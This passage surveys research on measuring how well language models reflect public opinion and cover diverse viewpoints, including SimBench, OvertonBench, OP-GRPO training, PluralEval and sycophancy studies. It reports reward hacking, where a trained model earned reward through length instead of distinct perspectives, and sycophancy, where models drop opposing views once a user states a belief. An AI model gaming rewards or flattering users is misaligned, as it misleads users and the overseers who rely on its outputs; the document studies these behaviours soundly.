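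The methods give different results because they set the model different tasks. Token probabilities show how likely the model is to give each answer itself, and post-training tends to concentrate them on one answer. In a sequence of 30 answers, the model can balance later answers against earlier ones, but the sample is so small that even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. A stated percentage is the model's estimate of how other people answer. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two methods the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Writing out a sequence instead of stating percentages increased the error by 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

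The low scores from 2023 therefore understate what the models had learned about public opinion. The scores remain relevant to what users see, because a user who asks a question once gets one answer drawn from the token probabilities. Researchers who want to simulate a survey can prompt the model for the percentages, then use ordinary software to draw answers at those rates.

On OpinionQA and the book ratings, GPT-4's estimates of how each group had answered were off by 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowdworkers' guesses. Beating crowdworkers is a low bar, because people are known to be poor at guessing the opinions of the other party, and such guesses are no substitute for a poll. The models also stereotyped Democrats in the book ratings. When answering as Democrats, they answered "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for actual Democrats. Showing the models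 the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced this error.

### How close models come now

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and tested 45 models on them. The questions also cover moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality. The score measures how much better a model's prediction *Q* is than an even split *U*, given the human answers *P*:

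$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

If an even split is 0.30 away from the human answers and the model is 0.18 away, the model scores 40. The researchers actually divide by the even split's average distance across the whole dataset, because dividing by its distance on a single question would mean dividing by zero when people split evenly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below 0, which is worse than predicting an even split. Even the best models often did worse than an even split on questions about conspiracy beliefs and about Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others.

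In SimBench, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as human answers became more divided (correlation −0.94), and post-training lowered the score on the most divided questions. However, the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the measurement method. The study used token probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the post-trained models, the method that worked best for each type.

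Five leading models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when asked about a specific group instead of a whole population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are, at 9.9 points, and smallest for men and women, at 1.2. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025. For the models of late 2026, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured accuracy in survey respondents. A model is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people:

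$$r = \frac{V}{G}, \qquad V = \text{average of } \sum_k \theta_k(1-\theta_k)$$

*G* is the model's average squared error, summed over the options, and *θ* is the true share of people choosing an option. For questions that split people 60 to 40, *V* is 0.48. A model typically off by 10 percentage points on each of the two options has a *G* of 0.02, so it is as accurate as a poll of 0.48/0.02 = 24 respondents.

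On 961 questions from older surveys, the predictions of 16 models were about as accurate as polls of between 6 and 23 respondents. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 23 and GPT-6 Astra second with 21. Guessing an even split across the answer options was about as accurate as a poll of 4. Using another population's real answer to the same question matched a poll of 10, which was better than any of the five small open models. The best model is therefore clearly useful, though a poll of 23 people is very small.

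The older results were public before the models were trained, so the models may have memorized some. Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American study, and between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programs. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models' training. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these and ranked in almost the same order. The higher figures reflect where the new polls took place, mainly the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. On surveys from Africa and Latin America and on GlobalOpinionQA, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

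Accuracy also varies a lot between questions. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of Fable 5.2's squared error, and a user can't tell in advance which questions those are. Comparing models does little to identify them, because when the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

These results mostly come from asking models to state percentages. Current models still do badly when they have to answer as individuals. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had GPT-6-sol and five other models answer eight policy questions as invented Korean citizens. The answer shares differed from those in national surveys by 23 to 31 percentage points. On one question about work and family, nearly all of GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens chose a position that only 61% of real respondents preferred.

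### Correcting and training models with survey data

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on three surveys and found that simply naming a group in the prompt does little to improve alignment. When the leading model in each of five families stated percentages, the average alignment score was 80.1 out of 100 without the group's name and 81.1 with it.

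A statistical correction worked better. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a regression that converts a model's predicted answer shares into the real ones, then applied it to new questions from the same survey. This raised alignment by 16.3% on average and helped in 95% of the settings they tried. One to ten questions with known human answers were often enough to fit the regression.

The correction can fix a general tendency, such as giving too large a share to the top answer, but it adds no information about a particular question. In an example from the study, a model gives two answers 20% each, while the true shares are 50% and 10%. The regression's only input is the 20% figure, so it adjusts both answers in the same way. The correction also raises alignment with some groups and lowers it with others. Average alignment with Central Africans rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while alignment with Australians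 and New Zealanders fell from 85.6 to 82.6.

Putting real poll results in the prompt gives the model information about the question itself. Bang and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to predict the answers of 20 American groups. Without real results, its predictions were as accurate as a poll of 27 respondents from each group. With the overall result for the same question in the prompt, they were as accurate as a poll of 163. Most of this gain requires only arithmetic, because adding the model's predicted difference between the group and the public to the real overall result was as accurate as a poll of 116.

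Developers can also train a model on survey distributions. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) reports that its training method reduces the real survey data needed by 53 to 69%. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 12 million published distributions from about 40 European countries. The model starts from the national result and predicts how a group differs from it. On 278 questions held out of training, the model's average total variation distance was 0.045, compared with 0.056 for assuming that every group matches the national result.

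This is a real but small improvement, and other methods sometimes do better. On a sample of new questions, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 had lower distances (0.037 and 0.033) than Imam's model (0.047). On recent surveys that mostly repeated earlier questions, reusing each group's last known difference from the national result was more accurate than using the model. Imam founded the company that sells the model and has released neither the model nor the training data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

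### Whether a model should match the polls

Matching a population's opinions may be the wrong goal for an assistant, because a perfect match would include the population's racist views. One set of answers also cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge both problems, so they present OpinionQA as a way for developers to notice whom a model misrepresents and warn against optimizing for it indiscriminately. Durmus and colleagues also aim to measure whose views a model over- or underrepresents, without prescribing the right balance.

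This reply works as long as researchers use the tests to describe a model. Even a developer who wants an assistant to take no side can learn from OpinionQA that the assistant's answers lean toward one group. The reply does not cover training a model to match survey distributions, because the match then becomes the goal. That goal makes sense for a tool that simulates surveys, but a developer would need a separate argument for applying it to an assistant.

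A multiple-choice test covers only part of an assistant's behavior. The post-trained models in OpinionQA chose the option to refuse as little as 1 to 2% of the time, although their developers had encouraged them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a leaning in multiple-choice answers also appears in ordinary conversation, where a model can qualify its answer or present several views.

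## Counting the viewpoints an answer covers: OvertonBench

OvertonBench measures how many of people's viewpoints a model covers in a single answer. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* as a measure of Overton pluralism. Earlier tests of Overton pluralism checked answers against the values in ValuePrism, or had a judge pick the more pluralistic of two answers. OvertonBench instead takes its viewpoints from participants and asks the people who hold each one whether an answer represents them.

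### From votes to viewpoints

The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen come from Model Slant, a study of how much political slant people see in models' answers, and are about American political issues such as whether to defund the police. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions written by people in many countries. Those questions include "Is piracy theft?" and "Should family always stick together?"

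The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States whose mix of age, gender, ethnicity and party matched the population. Each participant took three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. For every question, a participant:

1. wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters;
2. read answers from eight models in random order and rated from 1 to 5 how well each represented their perspective;
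3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

The earliest participants had no statements from other participants to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. They used statements from a pilot study for the political questions and had a language model write statements for the rest.

OvertonBench identifies viewpoints by grouping people who voted alike. It codes each vote as 1, −1 or 0 and forms the groups using a method adapted from Polis, a platform for public consultation. The method is a form of k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the group whose average votes are closest to theirs, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. Ordinary k-means needs a fixed number of groups, but this version starts a new group when someone is far from all the existing ones and merges groups that are nearly identical.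 Since nobody votes on every statement, it compares two people only on statements both have voted on.

For each question, the software tried 54 combinations of settings, with five random starts each. It kept the result with the highest silhouette score, which compares people's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1 and averaged 0.38, which indicates real but overlapping groups. The political questions had 9.6 viewpoints on average, and the others had 7.1.

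This method groups positions by participants' judgments rather than by a language model's measure of similarity. Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked the groups using who wrote each statement, information the clustering had not used. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other groups, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%.

However, the votes are sparse. If 60 people each voted on ten statements chosen at random from 60, any two people would have voted on fewer than two of the same statements on average. Some of the finer divisions may therefore depend on which statements people happened to see.

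### When a viewpoint counts as covered

An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4, which stands for "mostly represented". A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all *n* questions:

$$\text{OvertonScore}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|M(x_i)|}{|W(x_i)|}$$

Here *W*(*x*) is the set of participants' viewpoints on question *x*, and *M*(*x*) is the subset that the model's answer covers. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of participants who hold it.

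One question is whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Participants fell into six groups by viewpoint. One group, about 61% of participants, thought gun laws should be stricter. Another, about 5%, thought regulation is needed but the right to bear arms matters too. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered these two viewpoints, so its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Its weighted coverage is about 0.66, the two groups' combined share of participants. The other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

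The unweighted and weighted scores can differ widely. For a question about carbon emissions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues' poster lists three groups: 49 people who want strict rules, three who want regulation balanced against economic costs, and eight who oppose regulation. The answer from o4-mini argued for strict rules and covered only the first group. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach and covered only the second. Both answers have an unweighted score of 0.33, but the weighted score is 0.82 for o4-mini and 0.05 for Maverick.

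The paper's full results list a fourth viewpoint on this question. Judging by the percentages, only one person held it. Counting this viewpoint lowers both unweighted scores from 0.33 to 0.25 but hardly changes the weighted ones.

Other questions also have viewpoints held by only one person, because the software could form groups of a single participant. On a question about Russia as an ally, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints and scored 0.50. About four people (6.8% of participants) held those four viewpoints, so each had one holder. The unweighted score counts each of these viewpoints as much as the largest group's. Sorensen and colleagues proposed a minimum level of support for a viewpoint, but OvertonBench sets no fixed minimum.

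Small groups also pass the threshold more easily by luck. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of rating an answer 5 and a 40% chance of rating it 2. The expected rating is 3.8, so a large group's average will almost never reach 4, but a group of one will reach it 60% of the time.

The threshold departs slightly from the paper's formal definition, under which an answer covers a viewpoint if most of its holders feel represented. If five people give ratings of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, a majority feels mostly represented, but the average of 3.6 is below the threshold of 4. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reran the benchmark with thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9. The top three models stayed the same, although a typical change of threshold reversed the order of about five of the 28 pairs of models. They tried no threshold above 4. Lowering the threshold can only raise the scores, so how far the models fall short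 of a perfect score of 1 depends partly on this choice.

### What the eight models scored

The table gives the scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political | 45 other | All 60, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
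| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

The paper summarizes the overall scores as 0.35 to 0.41, which means a typical answer covered about two in five viewpoints. Only Google's Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average, so the order of the other seven models carries little information.

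A model that covered exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, and every model tested did much better. A model that covered only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524, which only DeepSeek V3 beat. The models therefore often failed to satisfy the people with the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group disagree about whether an answer represents them, which keeps the group's average rating below 4.

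The researchers also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers reached the threshold. The pooled score was 0.69 (0.77 when weighted), so nearly a third of the viewpoints were not covered by any model. A single text combining the eight answers might score below 0.69. Pooling gives each group eight chances to be satisfied, which lets luck raise the score, and people reading a combined text would see their own view next to others they reject. The study did not test an answer written to include every viewpoint, so we don't know how close to 1 a single text can score.

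The ranking changed sharply between the two sets of questions. o4-mini came first on the political questions and seventh on the PRISM questions, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the PRISM ones. All four results differ significantly from the average. DeepSeek V3 leads overall because three quarters of the benchmark's questions come from PRISM. If the two sets counted equally, o4-mini would lead with a score of about 0.38. o4-mini also came first in an earlier version of the study, in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues used 100 participants and 30 questions. This is expected, since those questions were political.

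All eight models scored lower on the political questions. The larger number of viewpoints on those questions probably explains little of the difference, because the number of viewpoints on a question correlated only weakly with coverage (−0.17).

### Can a language model replace the raters?

Collecting thousands of ratings for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge, a language model that rates in place of people, could predict them. Using only the 15 political questions, they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that person's ratings of seven answers, and had it predict the rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging the person's other seven ratings.

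The paper nevertheless reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human-rated scores and the judge's. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For each of the eight models, the researchers replaced that model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven, and compared the new ranking with the original. They then averaged the results. The two rankings in each comparison were therefore based on the same ratings for all but one model.

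The paper also lists the judge's scores for all eight models, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model | Score from people | Rank | Score from judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
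| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 62}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.26$$

The 0.26 measures how well the judge ranks the models by itself, while the 0.88 measures how little the ranking changes when one model's score comes from the judge. Even a judge that couldn't tell the models apart, and gave each one the average human score of about 0.28, would get about 0.94 by this one-at-a-time method, higher than Gemini's result.

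The correlation of 0.26 is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight models. It also depends heavily on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. The human scores are close together and come from 15 questions, so a second panel of people would probably not rank the models in exactly the same order either.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest using the judge to screen many versions of a model and keeping perhaps the best four to six for human raters. In their data, the judge's top four include three of the human top four, compared with an average of two for a random choice. Its top six include five of the human top six, compared with an average of 4.5 for a random choice. Screening this way would be slightly better than picking at random and could discard a good version. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated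 judges against people, particularly on viewpoints unfamiliar to the judge.

In the appendix, the researchers used the judge to score three newer models, all now out of date, on the political questions. xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.348, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188. The appendix ranks these predicted scores alongside those of the original eight models. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 are just behind o4-mini, and Gemini 3 Pro is last. The judge's scores for the original models were off by 0.046 on average and by 0.103 for Claude, and errors of that size could change the position of any of the three newer models.

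### The link with political neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models people judged more politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The correlation was −0.41 for the seven models and 15 questions that OvertonBench shares with Model Slant. The clearest case is o4-mini, which had the highest coverage and ranked as the second most slanted model in Model Slant.

Seven models are too few to establish such a link. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate link in the opposite direction. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, nevertheless cites the correlation as "proving" that pluralism is more than producing safe, centrist answers. Pluralism and neutrality differ by definition, since an answer can be neutral because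 it says almost nothing, but this difference does not depend on the correlation.

If the link is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer leaves out minority views, while an answer that presents several views can look biased next to another answer. Results on the carbon question suggest a second explanation. On that question, o4-mini argued for one side and satisfied 49 of 60 people, while Llama 4 Maverick's compromise satisfied a group of three. A model that takes the side of a large group raises its weighted score and can also look slanted, even if its answer presents only one view.

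### Feeling represented and being represented

OvertonBench measures whether people feel that an answer represents them. People who hold a view are well placed to notice when an answer presents a weak or distorted version of it. Software that only checks whether the view appears might count such a version as coverage.

But an answer that presents the whole range of viewpoints will include some that each reader rejects. A reader who opposes all gun control may give a 5 to an answer that presents only their own side, and a low rating to one that states their position fairly and then gives the case for stricter laws. A high rating can therefore reflect agreement rather than pluralism. Asking participants separately whether their view appears and whether the answer treats it fairly would help distinguish the two.

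*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) adapts the OvertonScore to measure the content of the text, checking whether models' explanations of their recommendations in medical dilemmas discuss values on both sides. Coverage averaged 0.86. A second score, for how evenly the explanations covered the two sides, averaged 0.61, and the models' recommendations were highly consistent. A model can thus mention opposing values in most of its answers while giving them less space and rarely changing its advice. The 0.86 isn't comparable with OvertonBench's scores, because covering two sides is easier than satisfying seven to ten groups of people.

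OvertonBench also doesn't measure validity. If an answer includes positions that none of the participants hold, its score will fall only if those positions make participants feel less well represented.

OvertonBench covers the viewpoints of English-speaking people in the United States in the mid-2020s. People from many countries wrote the PRISM questions, but only Americans answered them for this benchmark. On "Should women be mostly homemakers?" or "Do you believe in God?", a panel from another country could produce different groups and reverse the ranking of the models. A panel of sixty people per question will also miss many rare views. PluralEval, another benchmark, draws on online discussions instead of a recruited panel.

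### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

Once coverage can be measured numerically, developers can train a model to increase it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) does this with OP-GRPO, a method that trains a small model to present many perspectives without being asked to.

Fu and colleagues started from the situations in ValuePrism. More than half of these contained at least one redundant perspective, so they removed the duplicates and had another language model add perspectives where too few remained. The result was 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each. They call these perspectives "human reference perspectives", although language models wrote them and people reviewed many of them.

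The model first learns the format by imitating 16,000 example answers, each with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. Then, during reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to the same prompt, and software compares each answer's list with the reference list. The software uses a small model trained to recognize when two sentences express the same perspective. It matches each reference perspective to at most one sentence, so repeating a perspective adds no points for coverage. Each answer receives up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for format.

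Suppose there are ten reference perspectives, and an answer lists eight perspectives, of which five match the references and seven are distinct from one another. Its coverage of 5/10 earns 0.9 points and its uniqueness of 7/8 earns 0.2. With full marks for format, the total reward *R* is 1.3. The software then compares this with the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

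If *A* is positive, training makes answers like this one more likely, and if it's negative, less likely.

Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on held-out situations from their own dataset and on the 60 OvertonBench questions. In the first test, another model estimated how strongly an answer implied the reference perspectives, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the second, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted participants' ratings. "Prompted" models were instructed to discuss the topic from multiple perspectives.

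| Model | Own dataset | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On ValuePrism, the dataset they were trained on, the trained models beat the much larger GPT-5.4. This comparison favors them, because they had been trained on thousands of similar situations with reference lists in the same style. Part of the benefit carried over to OvertonBench, where the trained Qwen3-8B gained 0.09 over prompting and came close to GPT-5.4. The trained 3B model gained only 0.03 and fell well behind GPT-OSS-20B, which it had beaten easily on ValuePrism. The benefit may have carried over only partly because ValuePrism lists considerations, while OvertonBench groups people by their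 positions.

These OvertonBench scores are not comparable with the human ones. Fu and colleagues argue that the original judge often favors answers that take one stance over answers that present several, so they had their judge check whether an answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's view. This test is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, but it also suits the kind of answer they trained their models to write.

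Their judge may also be less accurate, because its prompt contains the participant's written view but none of that person's ratings of other answers. In the pilot study for OvertonBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.94 points with the written view alone and by 0.64 when it also had such ratings. No participants rated the trained models' answers, so it's unknown whether people would feel better represented by them.

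Training against a measure can also raise the score without improving the answers. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding repetition, the model's answers kept getting longer during training. Coverage stayed about the same, but the uniqueness score fell from about 98% to 91%. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earned reward through length instead of distinct perspectives. Restoring the reward kept the length stable.

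That reward penalizes repetition, but nothing in the scoring penalizes a distinct perspective that nobody holds. In one published example, a trained model lists ten perspectives on whether to play video games at work when there is nothing to do. They include a right to leisure, a right to privacy, a duty of self-care and a duty to contribute to society. Several overlap, and the study didn't ask people whether they hold any of them.

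## Taking viewpoints from public discussions: PluralEval

OvertonBench finds viewpoints by grouping participants' votes, so every new question needs new participants. Internet forums already contain people's views on a vast number of questions, in the words they used when arguing with one another. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) uses these discussions as the human reference for a test called PluralEval.

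### From comments to a list of viewpoints

The discussions come from WildSCOPE, a dataset of about 1,200 Reddit threads that the same researchers collected from the forums AskEconomics, AskPolitics and AmITheAsshole. For each thread, software splits the comments into opinions that each make a single claim. It then groups the opinions that express the same view and summarizes each group in a short statement. These statements are the reference viewpoints for the thread.

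PluralEval gives the model the thread's question and asks for a set number of opinions, such as ten, in one reply. An LLM judge then checks which reference viewpoints the reply expresses. PluralEval uses these matches to calculate coverage and validity, which it reports as recall and precision, the terms used in search engine research.

An invented thread shows the steps. A man asks whether he was wrong to refuse to lend his sister his car after she had dented it. The top comment, with 120 votes, makes two claims: the owner decides who drives a car, and the sister never paid for the dent. A second comment (40 votes) repeats that the owner decides. A third (30 votes) argues that relatives should help each other, and a fourth (10 votes) suggests lending the car for a deposit. The five claims reduce to four viewpoints:

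| Viewpoint in the thread | Votes | Closest opinion from the model |
|---|---|---|
| The owner decides who drives the car | 160 | "It's his property." |
| The sister never paid for the dent | 120 | "She's a careless driver." |
| Relatives should help each other | 30 | "Family comes first." |
| He could ask for a deposit | 10 | None |

The model's fourth opinion, that his insurance may not cover her, matches nothing in the thread. A strict judge finds two matches, so coverage and validity are both 2/4. A lenient judge also accepts "careless driver" as a match for the unpaid dent, which raises both scores to 3/4.

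The votes don't affect these scores. Mundada and colleagues use them to rank viewpoints by popularity, giving each claim the votes of the comment it came from. In the example, the complaint about the unpaid dent gets 120 votes, although readers may have voted for the comment because of its other claim.

PluralEval asks for ten opinions, so it measures what a model can list when asked for a range of views, whereas OvertonBench tests whether a model's usual answer satisfies people. Asking for ten opinions also limits the score. If a thread has 15 viewpoints and each opinion matches only one, coverage can't exceed 10/15.

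### How far to trust the judge

Two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions, and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge had matched opinions on the same topic that differed subtly. The sample was balanced between matches and non-matches, so it presumably had about 50 matches. If more than half of the 20 disagreements were false matches, people would reject between a fifth and two fifths of the matches the judge accepts. PluralEval's coverage scores are therefore probably too high.

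Mundada and colleagues reply that the judge is lenient toward every model, so comparisons between models are still valid. That holds only if it is about equally lenient toward all of them. A model that writes vague opinions gives a lenient judge more chances to find a match than a model that writes precise ones.

The grouping of claims has a similar weakness. Human evaluators preferred PluralEval's groups to those of another method based on language models 65.5% of the time, but some of its groups could still be paraphrases of each other. One of the paper's peer reviewers gave the example of "morally right" and "socially acceptable", which might be one viewpoint or two.

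The same reviewer asked for evidence that people see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that a rater would first have to know every viewpoint in the crowd. OvertonBench avoids this problem because its participants answer only about their own views, but PluralEval has no access to the people who wrote the comments.

### When the user reveals a belief

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when doing so makes its answer less accurate. Mundada and colleagues tested whether it reduces coverage, using threads with enough contradictory viewpoints to make a loss measurable. They asked models for the same number of opinions with and without a statement of the user's own belief. When the user stated a belief, the models covered fewer of the crowd's viewpoints and left out opposing views in particular.

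In the invented thread, the man might add that he thinks he was right to refuse. A sycophantic model could then replace "Family comes first" with another argument for refusing, and its coverage under the strict judge would fall from 2/4 to 1/4. He asked what other people might think, so his own opinion shouldn't change the answer. Coverage would probably fall less in threads where nearly everyone agrees, because there are fewer opposing views to drop.

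Models were also worse at judging which views are popular when the user had stated a belief. In this test, a model was given two viewpoints from a thread and had to pick the one with more votes. On random pairs from r/AmITheAsshole that were at least ten votes apart, GPT-4.1 was right 77.4% of the time when it had no information about the user and 71.2% when the user had stated a belief. Guessing would be right half the time, so the stated belief cut the model's advantage over chance by more than a fifth. The main version of the test always included the thread's most popular viewpoint, and the average gap between the two viewpoints was much larger, from 65 votes on AskEconomics to 144 on AskPolitics.

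Mundada and colleagues attribute this to training on human preferences, which can reward a model for agreeing. They didn't compare base models with post-trained versions of the same models, so their experiments don't isolate this cause.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that today's assistants fail mainly by agreeing sycophantically, not by covering too few viewpoints. PluralEval's results make the two hard to separate, because agreeing with the user lowered coverage. But sycophancy can't fully explain low coverage, since the models in OvertonBench missed more than half of the viewpoints without any participant telling them which view to take.

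### Training a model toward a group

In steerable pluralism, a model adopts a group's views, and learning to do so might also teach it to please people. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 13 American groups, such as Democrats, women and people with low incomes. They rewrote questions from OpinionQA as ordinary chat messages and paired each with replies for and against the group's most common answer.

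Three methods were used to adapt each model to each group's views: a one-line persona in the prompt, training to imitate the preferred replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. DPO worked best. On questions where the groups' most common answers differ, the untrained models chose the target group's answer 29.1% of the time, compared with 30.2% with the persona and 40.6% after DPO. DPO also slightly reduced how often they chose another group's answer, from 29.1% to 28.0%.

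The same amount of training helped some groups more than others. The models matched Democrats better than Republicans at the start, and DPO roughly doubled the gap. They also matched men better than women at first, but the gain for women was about three times the gain for men, so the models ended up matching women better.

Zhao and colleagues then ran seven measures of sycophancy on material that revealed nothing about the user's group. Three measures used 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had found the poster at fault, so validating the poster was unwarranted. The other four used factual questions. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others, the user challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?"

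The training raised some measures of sycophancy and lowered others, in a pattern that depended on the group, and the changes largely canceled out when averaged. A model could become less accommodating in tone but give in more often on substance. DPO matched the groups better than imitation did and caused less of the clearly harmful change, so a closer match to a group doesn't have to mean more sycophancy.

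These results come from a change in the model's weights, which affects even users who have revealed nothing about their group, whereas in PluralEval the model reacts to a belief in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure coverage, so it's unknown whether a model trained toward Republicans, for example, would also list fewer of the viewpoints that Republicans reject.

### Latent perspectives in book reviews

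Two reviewers of a novel can mention the same plot, characters and prose, but one may care mostly about the plot and the other about the prose. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) treat this pattern of emphasis as the reviewer's perspective, which is "latent" because no single sentence states it.

PluralEval used Goodreads reviews of 100 books. For each book, software grouped the sentences of 1,000 reviews by meaning into "aspects". It then counted how many of each review's sentences belonged to each aspect, and used these counts to sort the reviews into five groups, called "perspectives". Five models wrote 100 reviews of each book, and the software assigned these to the existing aspects and perspectives.

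A sample of reviews can miss a rare perspective by chance, even if people wrote all of them. Majer and colleagues therefore held back other human reviews and scored an equally large sample of them as a benchmark. The human sample covered 97.6% of the perspectives, so chance explains very little of the models' shortfall. When each model wrote its reviews as a range of personas, the scores were:

| Model | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
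|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 50.4% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders. Gemini's reviews mentioned almost everything that people mention but combined it in only one or two of the five ways. A developer who measured only aspects would choose Gemini as the most pluralistic model, even though it ranks last on perspectives.

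The perspective scores need some caution because they vary widely from book to book, and with only five perspectives, each one is worth 20 percentage points. The software also used sentence counts instead of proportions, so it treats a long review and a short one with the same emphasis as different. If a model's reviews are all about the same length, the software may group them together for that reason alone.

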